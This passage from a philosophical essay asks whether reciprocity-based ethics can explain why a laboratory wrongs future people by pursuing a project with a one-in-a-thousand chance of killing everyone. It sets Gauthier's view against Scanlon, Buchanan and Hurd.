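On the middle position, future people count even though they can do nothing to us. Contrary to step 2 of the extreme-case argument, a risk also does not become more unfair the less its bearer imposes in return. A surgeon can appeal to his patient's need and consent instead of reciprocity, and operating on her is no less fair than driving past her on his way to work. The laboratory may likewise have another defence against the girl's complaint. It could try to show that she stands to gain enough from the project, that the risk is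 negligible compared with background risks, or that every alternative would put her in more danger.

Druzin and colleagues defend a legal duty that fits the first step, since a right to life does not depend on what its holder can do to others. The rule in *Principles for the AGI Race* is one way to fill in the last step, but a "net benefit" might go entirely to other people. If four hundred million patients gain and the girl does not, the total may be positive, but she has received nothing in exchange for the danger she faces, which matters to someone who starts from her claim.

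A follower of Gauthier will reject the first step, because the living would have to give something up to protect the girl's distant successors and would get nothing in return. The middle position gives him no new reason to accept it. Its defenders have to take the claim from another theory, such as Buchanan's subject-centred justice or Scanlon's contractualism, and reciprocity then settles very little about future people, because it rules out one defence and leaves the others to be judged on their merits. Hurd would object that the girl has a claim only against being harmed, so the laboratory does not wrong her if the project succeeds. But on that view, the laboratory wrongs her only in the outcome where nobody is left to hold it responsible.

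The middle position also gives never-born people no added protection, since the first step covers them only if never existing is a harm. But it improves the answer to Decker. Drivers can appeal to reciprocity to justify endangering other drivers. The child who plays outside cannot justify the risk she adds to people born later in this way, but that risk is minute, and a rule against such risks would forbid her to lead an ordinary life. The laboratory cannot say either of these things about a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone.
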